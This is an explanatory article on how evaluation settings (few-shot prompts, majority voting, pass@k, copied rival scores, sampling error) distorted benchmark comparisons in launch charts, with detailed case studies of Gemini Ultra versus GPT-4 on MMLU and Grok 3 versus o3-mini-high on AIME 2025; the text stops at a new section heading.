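# Disputes over evaluation settings in frontier model launch announcements

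## What must be the same before two benchmark scores can be compared?

An AI developer's announcement of a new language model usually includes a chart comparing the model's scores on public benchmarks with those of rival models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is normally the percentage the model got right. Several of these charts drew complaints because the scores they compared came from different procedures. The best-known cases are Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 in December 2023, xAI's comparison of Grok 3 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in February 2025, and a series of coding scores that left out some of the benchmark's tasks.

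Three benchmarks matter for these disputes. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. Its test set has roughly 14,000 questions with four options each, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025). AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for US high-school students and a qualifier for the national olympiad. It has 30 new questions each year, and every answer is a single number, so a program can mark it. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from real issue reports in open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code and gets credit for a task only if the project's tests then pass.

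A benchmark score depends on both the model and the procedure used to test it. *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs models on newly released mathematics competitions, gave the 2025 AIME questions to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at three effort levels. The scores were 61.7%, 84.2% and 91.7%. A chart could accurately label any of these as o4-mini's score on AIME 2025.

Evaluation settings are everything besides the model that affects the score: the prompt, the number of attempts, the selection rule, the task set, the harness, the tools and the computing budget. In a matched comparison, both models are tested under the same settings.

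### The prompt

A benchmark prompt often contains more than the question. A 5-shot prompt shows the model five solved examples first, and a 0-shot prompt shows none. The prompt may also ask for a chain of thought (CoT), reasoning text that the model writes before its final answer. The number of examples and the use of CoT can each raise or lower a score, so a reader can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reused the same eight worked examples as earlier work when comparing arithmetic results, so that the prompt could not account for the difference.

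Prompt layout matters too, though less. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reran small open reasoning models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), changing one detail at a time. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it shifted AIME scores by less than 2 points. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, changing the order of the options or the right answer's position mostly shifted scores by more than 5 points. A frontier model may well be less sensitive to these changes.

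### Attempts and the selection rule

Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. A tester can avoid this by taking the greedy answer, the one produced by always choosing the most probable next token. Otherwise the tester has to decide how many attempts the model gets and how to score them.

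The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of questions the model answers correctly with one attempt each. Testers often average it over repeated runs, which makes the score steadier without giving the model an advantage. *MathArena* averages four runs.

Under pass@k, a question counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose the model answers a given question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

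pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The formula applies to one question at a time, but a benchmark score is an average over questions, so putting the overall pass@1 score into the formula gives the wrong result. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples. If every problem had had p = 0.288, the second figure would have been almost 100%. It was lower because some problems were easy for Codex, while others it failed in all 100 samples.

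The tester has to estimate p. Inserting the observed success rate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average when k is above 1. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimate relies on independent samples. An agent's attempts are not independent if it sees the first one fail and then tries something else.

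The more serious problem with pass@k is that somebody has to recognise the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe the winning sample as "picked by an oracle" that already knows the tests. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and an oracle. It solved 44.5% when the testers submitted only the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. The selection rule accounted for the 33-point difference between the last two scores, so the number of attempts alone does not describe the setting.

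Consensus@k grades only the most frequent of a model's k answers, so it needs no oracle. Developers write it as cons@64 or maj@32, where the number is the number of samples. Wang and colleagues introduced the method as "self-consistency". With 40 samples per question, it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. CoT@32, a label Google used in the Gemini Ultra launch, refers to a variant in which the model writes 32 chains of thought and the majority answer counts only if agreement passes a threshold.

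A two-question test is enough to show that the three measures differ. On the first question, 40% of samples give the right answer, and three different wrong answers appear in 20% each. On the second, 30% of samples give the right answer, 50% give one wrong answer, and 20% give another.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| consensus@64 | about 96% | about 3% | about 50% |
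| pass@64 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In 64 samples of the first question, the right answer gets about 26 votes on average and each wrong answer about 13, so the vote usually picks the right answer. On the second question, the right answer averages 19 votes and the leading wrong answer 32, so the vote nearly always picks a wrong answer, and the model does far worse than it would with a single attempt. The model is almost certain to pass both questions under pass@64, which requires only one correct answer in 64 samples.

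Voting therefore helps only where the right answer is the most frequent one. The right answer doesn't need a majority, and it doesn't have one on the first question. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof that, as the number of samples grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one approaches 1 if the right answer is more probable, 0 if it is less probable, and one half if the two are equally probable.

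Real tests contain both kinds of question. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems and found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3% respectively, because accuracy on a few problems improved greatly. For stronger models, mathematics problems tend to be more like the first question. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, went from 77.9% at pass@1 to 86.7% with voting on AIME 2024.

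Consensus@k and pass@k scores also shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, even though both use k attempts. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that the majority vote over 16 responses was right in 78.4% of cases, while the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 in 87.7%.

### Task set, harness and effort level

Two scores on the same benchmark may cover different tasks if a tester ran only a subset, as in the disputed SWE-bench Verified results. This is harmless if the tester chose the subset at random. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a test for the difference between two models that works even when each report used its own random subset of the questions. But if tasks were left out because they would not run on the tester's machines, the subset is not random, and the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full benchmark.

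The same questions can also circulate in different versions. Some AIME problems come with a diagram, which some public copies of the test describe in code and others omit. Zhu and colleagues found that scores differed by up to 3.9 points between versions, more than one AIME question is worth, and that models mostly scored higher on the copy with complete figures.

The harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model during a test. It supplies prompts, tools and memory, and submits the model's answers. It does little on multiple-choice questions, but on SWE-bench Verified it determines whether the model can search the project's files, run the code and read the error messages before committing to a change. A coding score therefore largely measures the model and harness together.

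Even a plain mathematics test needs some of this setup. *MathArena* caps each response at 64,000 tokens and uses a program to extract and check the final answer. If the cap cuts a response short, or the program misreads a correct fraction, the model gets no credit for that question. On a 30-question test, each such error lowers the score for a single run by 3.3 percentage points. *MathArena* uses a second model to check the program's grading, and people review any disagreements.

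Effort level is a product setting that controls how much a reasoning model computes before it answers. The o4-mini scores above differ by 30 points between low and high effort, while the three best models in the same AIME table, each at its strongest listed setting, are within about 4 points of one another. Across the four competitions that *MathArena* used, one run of o4-mini cost an average of $0.36 at low effort and $1.97 at high. Two models run at "high" may not get equal budgets, because each developer defines its own labels.

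### Copied scores

A developer can test the rival's model itself or copy the rival's score from another publication. A copied score depends on the other tester's settings, including details that nobody wrote down.

Two honest measurements of the same model can differ by several points. *MathArena* and Zhu and colleagues both ran DeepSeek's small distilled models on AIME 2025 and reported averaged pass@1. For the 32-billion-parameter model, *MathArena* reported 60.0% and Zhu and colleagues 56.6%. *MathArena*'s scores were lower for the 14-billion model (49.2% against 52.0%) and for the smallest, at 1.5 billion (20.0% against 23.7%). Part of the difference is probably chance, because *MathArena* averaged four runs and Zhu and colleagues averaged 64. Still, a developer who measured its own model and copied a rival's reported score could gain or lose several points without making any obvious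 choice about settings.

A developer that measures a rival's model again may not find the settings that suit it, because the developer has less reason to look for them. *MathArena* deals with this by running every model with the settings its provider recommends.

### Sampling error

Matched settings do not remove chance. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions and works out how far the score would typically move with a different draw. For n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, and a score of p, the standard error is

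sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 80% | about 7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 75% | about 2 points |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 87% | about 0.3 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the interval for a score of 80% on AIME is 66% to 94%. The SWE-bench Verified figure may be a little too small because the formula treats results on different questions as independent, while the benchmark's tasks come from a limited number of projects.

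When two models are tested separately, the gap between their scores has more error than either score. The error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or about 10 points for two AIME scores near 80%. If both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question reduces the error, because models tend to find the same questions hard. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the error in the AIME example falls to about 7 points, the same as for one score. This calculation requires the results for each question, or at least the correlation, so it can't be done with only a copied percentage.

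Repeated runs remove only part of the uncertainty in a benchmark score. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their 64-run averages, AIME scores changed by at most 1.4 points. But more runs on the same 30 questions cannot show how the model would have done on 30 others. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and that no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. Enough runs can therefore show which model scores higher on AIME 2025, but a developer who claims that its model is better at mathematics needs to test it on more questions.

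Gaps in launch charts are often small by this standard. *MathArena* could not distinguish between its top three models, whose average scores over 143 questions from four competitions were within 1.5 points of each other. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

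## Did Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on MMLU?

Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023. Gemini Ultra, the largest of the three, was not yet available to the public, so outsiders had little besides Google's benchmark scores to judge it by. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023), Google's chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory, reported that Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU and said it was the first model to outperform human experts on the test. The expert score of 89.8% came from the original benchmark. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, made the same claim to the press, according to Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck*. Google reported a score of 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which had held the record.

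Those two model scores came from different settings. Gemini Ultra's was a CoT@32 score, which uses 32 chains of thought per question. GPT-4's was a 5-shot score that Google had copied from OpenAI. Google did have matched comparisons, and the Gemini Team at Google (2023), in *Gemini*, the technical report on the models, published them:

| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
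| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% (copied) | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Plain majority of 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 |
| *Launch comparison (unmatched)* | *90.0% (CoT@32)* | *86.4% (5-shot)* | *Gemini Ultra by 3.6* |

Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 under only one setting in the table, CoT@32. The launch comparison overstated that lead by about 0.9 points, a fairly small error. The bigger problem is that readers who saw only the launch comparison couldn't tell that GPT-4 was ahead on the usual 5-shot test.

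The reversal is too large to be explained by chance. With about 14,000 questions, the gap between two separately tested models has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so each model's 2.7-point lead is more than six standard errors. The greedy scores are statistically tied.

The claim that Gemini Ultra beat human experts is much weaker. The model scored 0.24 points, or about 34 questions, above the 89.8% expert figure, and the standard error of its score was about 0.25 points. The expert figure was also partly a guess. Under the other three settings, Gemini Ultra scored 4.8 to 6.1 points below that figure.

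### How CoT@32 chooses an answer

The Gemini Team called its method "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought". It differs from ordinary majority voting in what happens when the samples disagree. For each question:

1. The model answers 32 times, writing a chain of thought each time.
2. The tester counts the answers. If the share of samples behind the most frequent answer is above a threshold, the tester grades that answer.
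3. If the share is below the threshold, the tester discards all 32 samples and grades the model's greedy answer, which the model gives without a chain of thought.

For each model, the team chose the threshold that worked best on MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test questions. It used 8 samples instead of 32 for Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model.

Suppose the threshold is 60% (a made-up value), so an answer needs at least 20 of the 32 votes. If 25 samples give option B on a question, B has 78% of the votes, and the tester grades B even if the model's greedy answer was D.

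On another question, 13 samples choose A, 11 choose C, 5 choose B and 3 choose D. A's 41% share is below the threshold, so the tester ignores the vote and grades the greedy answer, which is C. The model therefore gets the question right if C is correct and wrong if A is correct, whereas a plain majority vote would have done the reverse.

A threshold of zero makes the procedure a plain majority vote, and a threshold that no vote can reach makes it greedy answering. The best threshold on the validation questions therefore can't do worse than either method there, and it should rarely do much worse on the test. Whether it does much better depends on the model, and it helps if the vote is reliable when the samples agree and the greedy answer is more reliable than the vote when they don't.

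Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the method let Gemini "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" and led to significant improvements over its first impression. But on the questions where the 32 chains of thought disagreed most, which presumably include many of the difficult ones, the graded answer was the model's first impression. Reasoning and voting on every question raised Gemini Ultra's score only from 84.0% to 85.0%.

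### Why the lead depends on the threshold

The appendix scores make it possible to work out where the other five points came from. Above the threshold, CoT@32 and the plain vote give the same answer. Below it, CoT@32 and greedy answering give the same answer. The 6.0-point difference between CoT@32 and greedy answering must therefore come entirely from questions above the threshold, and the 5.0-point difference between CoT@32 and the plain vote entirely from questions below it. (This assumes that Google used the same samples and greedy answers for all three scores.)

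| | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Effect of voting above the threshold | +6.0 | +3.1 |
| Effect of voting below the threshold | −5.0 | about 0 |
| Plain majority vote | 85.0% | about 87.3% |

Voting gained Gemini Ultra a net of about 840 correct answers on questions where its samples agreed and lost it a net of about 700 where they didn't. The threshold procedure kept the gain and avoided the loss. GPT-4 gained about 430 correct answers from voting and lost roughly none, so the threshold had no losses to prevent.

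The Gemini Team's explanation was that chains of thought can make a model's answers worse when the model is clearly inconsistent. That fits Gemini Ultra's scores, but it also means that the threshold corrected a weakness that GPT-4 didn't show on this test. If each model's answers had been chosen by an ordinary vote among its 32 chains of thought, GPT-4 would have won by more than two points.

None of this makes the 90.04% invalid. Google ran GPT-4 through the same procedure with its own threshold, and tuning a single number on separate validation questions is ordinary practice. A user could also run the procedure in principle, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But it takes 32 long answers to each question, plus a short one when the vote fails, while the 5-shot test takes one short answer. Google also developed the procedure while working on Gemini, and nobody made a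 similar effort to find one that suited GPT-4 until Microsoft did a week later.

### How solid is GPT-4's 5-shot lead?

The 5-shot comparison also has a problem, because GPT-4's score of 86.4% was OpenAI's measurement. When Google ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's public interface in November 2023, the greedy score was 84.2%, 2.2 points lower. Gemini Ultra's 5-shot and greedy scores differed by only 0.3 points, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two settings were similar and that Google couldn't reproduce OpenAI's number.

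In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) used HELM, Stanford's open-source evaluation software, to test many models with a single 5-shot procedure. They used the same five examples per subject for every model and published every prompt and answer. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below OpenAI's figure. One likely reason is that OpenAI had tested an internal version of the model that outsiders could not use. Prompt differences could also explain some of the gap.

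Mai and Liang's 82.4% for GPT-4 and Google's 83.7% for Gemini Ultra don't show that Gemini Ultra won. Mai and Liang's procedure also gave other commercial models lower scores than their developers reported: Claude 2.1 scored 5.0 points lower, Claude 3 Opus 2.2 and Gemini Pro 1.8. Gemini Ultra might well have scored lower too, but their published comparison didn't include it. The results show only that GPT-4's 2.7-point lead at 5-shot is about as large as the disagreement between testers over GPT-4's own score. Copying a reported score may therefore introduce a substantial error, even though the sampling error is small.

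Google could have made a more self-serving choice than the published 86.4% for GPT-4. Its own greedy measurement of GPT-4 would have widened the gap in the launch chart to almost six points. According to the chart's caption, Google used published GPT-4 scores where they existed and measured the rest itself. That rule is reasonable for filling in a table, but on MMLU it led Google to show a 5-shot score for GPT-4 even though it had already measured GPT-4 with CoT@32, the setting behind Gemini Ultra's score.

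### Mixed settings on other benchmarks

MMLU was the most visible case, but it wasn't the only one. The Gemini Team's main table of text results compares Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 on eight other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school math | 94.4% | 92.0% | majority of 32 against fine-tuning and 5-shot CoT |
| DROP | reading and arithmetic | 82.4 | 80.9 | variable number of examples against 3-shot |
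| MATH | competition math | 53.2% | 52.9% | both 4-shot |
| BIG-Bench Hard | multi-step reasoning | 83.6% | 83.1% | both 3-shot |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 74.4% | 67.0% | both 0-shot |
| Natural2Code | Python programming | 74.9% | 73.9% | both 0-shot |
| WMT23 | translation | 74.4 | 73.8 | both 1-shot |
| HellaSwag | common-sense questions | 87.8% | 95.3% | both 10-shot |

GSM8K is the worst of these cases because the text and the table contradict each other. In the text, *Gemini* reports that Gemini Ultra reached 94.4% with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting and self-consistency (majority voting), against a previous best of 92% "with the same prompting technique". The table labels Gemini Ultra's score as a majority vote over 32 samples, but it labels GPT-4's as supervised fine-tuning (further training on solved examples) and a 5-shot CoT prompt, with no mention of voting. The contradiction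 appears in the December 2023 copy of the paper and in a later version.

The table doesn't show which model led on GSM8K under matched settings, because it has no single-answer score for Gemini Ultra and no majority-vote score for GPT-4. Voting usually helps on grade-school math, which favours Gemini Ultra here, while fine-tuning on similar problems would favour GPT-4. Either effect could be larger or smaller than the 2.4-point gap.

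On DROP, Gemini Ultra received a varying number of examples, while GPT-4 always received three. Again, there are no scores for the two models under the same setting, and the gap is only 1.5 points.

The remaining six rows list the same number of examples for both models. Gemini Ultra leads in five of them, mostly by a point or less, but by 7.4 points on HumanEval. These labels don't guarantee a matched comparison, because Google copied GPT-4's HumanEval and HellaSwag scores, and two prompts with ten examples each can still use different examples. But the results don't support the idea that Gemini Ultra's leads came only from mismatched settings. On MATH, Google's launch comparison used its own measurement of GPT-4, 52.9%, instead of a lower published score of 50.3%.

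The dispute over GPT-4's large win on HellaSwag is about training data. The Gemini Team reported that a hundred additional training steps on certain website extracts raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0% with one example in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 92.3%, also with one example. The team concluded that the benchmark is sensitive to the contents of a model's training data, and it kept Gemini Ultra's lower, uncontaminated score in its table.

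The image results also include a mixed comparison. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt and 62.4% with a majority vote over 32 attempts. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 56.8% with one attempt. In its introduction, the Gemini Team used the 62.4% and reported a lead of more than 5 points, but the lead was 2.6 points with one attempt each. The team also wrote that Gemini Ultra was ahead in five of the six disciplines, which is true only with voting. With one attempt each, GPT-4V was ahead in business as well as science, leaving Gemini Ultra ahead in four.

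Here the publicity was more careful than the technical report. Pichai and Hassabis cited 59.4% for MMMU, the score that did match GPT-4V's.

### The smaller model

The same mismatch affected Gemini Pro, which people could use in December 2023. The Gemini Team's table gave it 79.13% on MMLU with CoT@8, next to 70% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at 5-shot. ITPro's *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race* repeated the two numbers without the settings, so readers saw a 9-point lead. With both models at 5-shot, Gemini Pro scored 71.8% and its lead was 1.8 points. Five other models in the table scored higher than Gemini Pro at 5-shot, including Google's older PaLM 2-L, at 78.4%.

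Because Gemini Pro was available, outsiders could check its score. The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got 64.1% at 5-shot and 60.6% with chain of thought. Some of the shortfall may have come from Google's safety filters, which blocked answers to certain questions that the researchers then counted as wrong. The chain-of-thought figure also doesn't test Google's 79.13%, because the researchers didn't use the threshold procedure. Chain of thought lowered the score in this test, a possibility the Gemini Team had given as its reason for falling back on the greedy answer.

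Mai and Liang later measured a 5-shot score of 70.0% for Gemini Pro, much closer to Google's. Nobody outside Google could run a similar check on Gemini Ultra at launch.

### What critics objected to, and how Google answered

Google had published scores from comparable setups, so critics found them quickly. In *Gemini vs. GPT4*, a discussion thread on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, Patrick von Platen, who worked there, asked whether Gemini was better than GPT-4 and answered "not really", based only on such scores. Each model scored higher on two of the four benchmarks he listed (5-shot MMLU, MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and HellaSwag), but GPT-4 led by far larger margins.

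However, his list leaves out HumanEval, Natural2Code and WMT23, where the number of examples also matched and Gemini Ultra led. With those included, Gemini Ultra wins five of seven benchmarks. A fairer reading of the whole table would be that Gemini Ultra is roughly level with GPT-4 on text and better at programming, at least if the copied HumanEval score is sound.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was suspicious that the score was 90.04%, just above both a round number and the expert estimate. It exceeds 90% by about six questions, which is odd but isn't evidence of manipulation by itself. The Gemini Team openly stated that it had compared several methods and reported the one that gave Gemini Ultra its highest accuracy. This suggests a possible, more ordinary explanation, because if a team keeps trying methods until a score passes a milestone, the score will often end up just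 past it. It isn't known whether Google worked that way.

Mowshowitz treats the honesty of a laboratory's capability reporting as a sign of how seriously it takes safety, and he saw worrying signs in Google's. Among the reactions he collected, the pseudonymous commentator Roon thought the MMLU result "a bit fake / unfair terms" but the HumanEval gain real, while the investor Joey Krug thought Google had fudged its benchmarks across the board. The tables support Roon's view better than Krug's, because the mismatches in them affect only a minority of the rows.

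Google argued that it had disclosed everything. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?* relays a reply from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who correctly pointed out that the technical report compares the models under the same settings and that Gemini Ultra stays ahead when both use CoT@32. The newsletter noted that GPT-4 leads when both use 5-shot, and called the comparison in Google's blog post flawed. It suggested that people would have forgiven the MMLU comparison if Google had not released a staged demonstration video on the same day.

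Google's disclosure of the results is a good defence of the report. The main table included both pairs of MMLU scores, the appendix gave the full breakdown, and the copy archived on 11 December shows that Google had published them within five days of the launch. Readers can reconstruct the comparison only because Google disclosed these figures. If it had left out the 83.7% score, critics could have suspected a problem but not shown it.

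In the launch material, Pichai and Hassabis mentioned a "new benchmark approach to MMLU" but didn't say that GPT-4's score was obtained without it. Google's product page was clearer. It labelled GPT-4's 86.4% as 5-shot and reported, and a footnote said that "evaluations of previous SOTA [state-of-the-art] models use different prompting techniques". The surviving copy of the page also advertises Gemini 1.5, a model from February 2024, so it doesn't show whether the footnote was there on launch day.

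Even with the footnote, a reader would learn only that the settings differed, not that matching them at 5-shot reverses the result or that Google already had a CoT@32 score for GPT-4. Using that score, 87.3%, instead of 86.4% would have narrowed Google's lead by less than a point and removed most of the objection. The Decoder, a technology news site, made a similar complaint in its launch coverage, that Google kept the numbers for both prompting methods in the technical report, off "the big stage". Google's claim about human experts was still on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Ultra* page in December 2024.

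### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded about a week after the launch with a better prompt for GPT-4. Its researchers had earlier developed Medprompt, a combination of prompting strategies, for medical questions. With a modified version, Medprompt+, GPT-4 scored 90.10% on MMLU, The Decoder reported. That was 0.06 percentage points above Gemini Ultra, or about eight questions, far too small a gap to show that either model was better. Microsoft also reported 95.27% for GPT-4 on GSM8K with no solved examples in the prompt, against Gemini Ultra's 94.4%, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft proves that GPT-4 can beat Google Gemini Ultra*.

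The headline on that article makes the same mistake as Google's chart, because Microsoft compared GPT-4 under Medprompt+ with Gemini Ultra under CoT@32. Outsiders had no access to Gemini Ultra, so nobody could publish its score under Medprompt+. Microsoft did show that GPT-4 could score higher than the 87.29% it got under CoT@32. GPT-4's reported MMLU scores range from 82.4% with Mai and Liang's standard prompt to 90.10% with Medprompt+. That range is more than twice as wide as the lead Google announced, though some of it may reflect different versions of the model.

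## Did Grok 3 beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2025?

Grok 3 did not beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2025 when each model had one attempt per question. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented its Grok 3 models in a livestream on 17 February 2025 and published a blog post two days later. xAI's chart for AIME 2025 put two Grok 3 models above o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort level. But the Grok models scored higher only when a vote among 64 answers decided their response to each question, while o3-mini-high's score came from single answers.

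Each Grok bar had a solid part for pass@1 and a lighter extension that reached up to consensus@64, the score when only the most frequent of 64 answers counts. The bar for o3-mini-high was solid, with no extension. Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter, gives the values:

| Model | pass@1 | consensus@64 | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% | 16.0 points |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% | 8.8 points |
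| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in the chart | unknown |

The order depends on which part of the bars a reader compares. By the solid bars, which show single attempts, o3-mini-high leads Grok 3 mini by 4.6 points and Grok 3 by 9.3. By the tops of the bars, which include the Grok models' voting scores, Grok 3 comes first, Grok 3 mini second and o3-mini-high last.

xAI did disclose the setting. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the blog post, the 93.3% comes with the explanation "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The text doesn't mention the 77.3%, which is probably closer to what a user would get by pressing the Think button. People who had seen only the livestream were less well informed. On 18 February an X user called wh was still guessing that the light blue areas might be "best of N scores", according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025). If so, wh reasoned,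 Grok 3 was roughly at the level of o1, OpenAI's older reasoning model. The areas represented votes, not best-of-N selection, but the inference holds up reasonably well on this test. *MathArena* measured 81.7% for o1 at medium effort, between the pass@1 scores of the two Grok models.

### Where o3-mini-high's score came from

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, before the exam took place, so its launch post had no AIME 2025 score. xAI took o3-mini-high's score from *MathArena*, which averages four runs and doesn't use voting, so xAI had no consensus score to copy. The *MathArena* paper gives 86.7%, and the 86.6% in xAI's chart is presumably a rounding difference.

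It doesn't explain why xAI didn't measure a 64-run score for o3-mini-high. Some developers had access to o3-mini through OpenAI's API from the day of its release. One run of o3-mini-high on a 30-question competition cost *MathArena* an average of $1.92, so 64 runs would have cost about $123, a small amount for a company with a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

Copying from *MathArena* did have the advantage that neither company had produced the number. AIME 2025 was also a better test than AIME 2024. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 questions than human results on the two exams would predict, probably because those questions were in their training data. Eight of the 2025 problems had also appeared online in a similar form, though these were mostly easy ones.

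o3-mini-high's 9.3-point lead over Grok 3 is slightly less than three questions out of 30. It is weak evidence that o3-mini-high is better at mathematics in general, because the standard error of such a gap is 7 to 10 points. It is stronger evidence about these 30 questions, where chance only affects the models' answers. Single-run scores can still vary widely, and in *Evaluation is All You Need*, one small model scored anywhere from 43.3% to 70.0% on AIME 2025. But o3-mini-high is more consistent. On half of the exam, it gave a mixture of right and wrong answers to only three questions, which suggests that its four-run average would typically move by about 2 points if someone repeated the test. Its lead over Grok 3 is well outside that range. The 4.6-point lead over Grok 3 mini is less secure, especially since xAI's post doesn't give the number of runs behind its pass@1 scores.

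### Fifteen questions or thirty?

The AIME has two papers of 15 questions each. Students took AIME I on 6 February 2025 and AIME II on 12 February. xAI wrote that it had tested its models on the exam "released just 7 days ago on Feb 12th", which would be AIME II alone. *MathArena*'s 86.7% covers both papers.

One question is worth 6.7 points on a single 15-question exam and 3.3 points on both exams combined. Grok 3's 93.3% could therefore mean 14 of 15 or 28 of 30, and its apparent lead over o3-mini-high could be one question or two. Grok 3 mini's 90.8% doesn't show which, because it isn't a whole number of questions either way (13.6 of 15 or 27.2 of 30). xAI must therefore have averaged several rounds of voting or given partial credit for ties.

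The distinction matters because o3-mini-high did much better on one paper than on the other. *Control-R* (2025), a paper about controlling how long models reason, reproduces the results for AIME I, and the AIME II score follows by subtraction:

| | AIME I | AIME II | Both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| o3-mini-high, pass@1 | 80.0% | about 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Value of one question | 6.7 points | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |

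The subtraction assumes that both figures come from the same four runs. The next three models in the AIME I table (o1, o3-mini at medium effort and DeepSeek-R1) also scored 7 to 10 points higher on AIME II.

If xAI tested only on AIME II, its chart also mixed two task sets, and the fair score for o3-mini-high is 93.3%. With one attempt per question, o3-mini-high would then lead Grok 3 by 16 points and match the score that Grok 3 reached with 64 attempts.

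xAI more likely used both papers and described them loosely. When Grok 3 Mini later became available to developers, *MathArena* tested it at high effort on both papers and got 81.7%, almost the same as the 82% in xAI's chart. If xAI had used only the paper that strong models found easier, its score should have been several points higher. This isn't proof, because xAI was still training the models in February and *MathArena* may have tested a different version. *MathArena* lists no AIME score for the full Grok 3, so there is no similar check for that model.

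### What the two companies said

On 20 February, Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". He called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model" but claimed o3-mini was better in every evaluation. Another OpenAI employee complained that xAI's chart left out o3-mini-high's consensus@64 score, LatestLY reported.

The narrower complaint is correct, but Power's claim goes too far, at least if it includes the smaller Grok model. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, the science test GPQA and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Grok 3 mini lost to o3-mini-high on AIME 2025. So xAI had real single-attempt wins to advertise, although they belonged to a model it had announced but not yet released.

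Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied to Power: "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used". He attached a chart of scores on AIME 2024, the test for which OpenAI had introduced its own shaded bars.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Grok Grok* that xAI wasn't lying in these charts but was "more or less cheating", because the light blue area wasn't a fair comparison with the other models. That seems about right. Every number in the chart may be accurate, and xAI labelled the voting, but the heights of the bars give readers a misleading ranking.

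### Did OpenAI draw its charts the same way?

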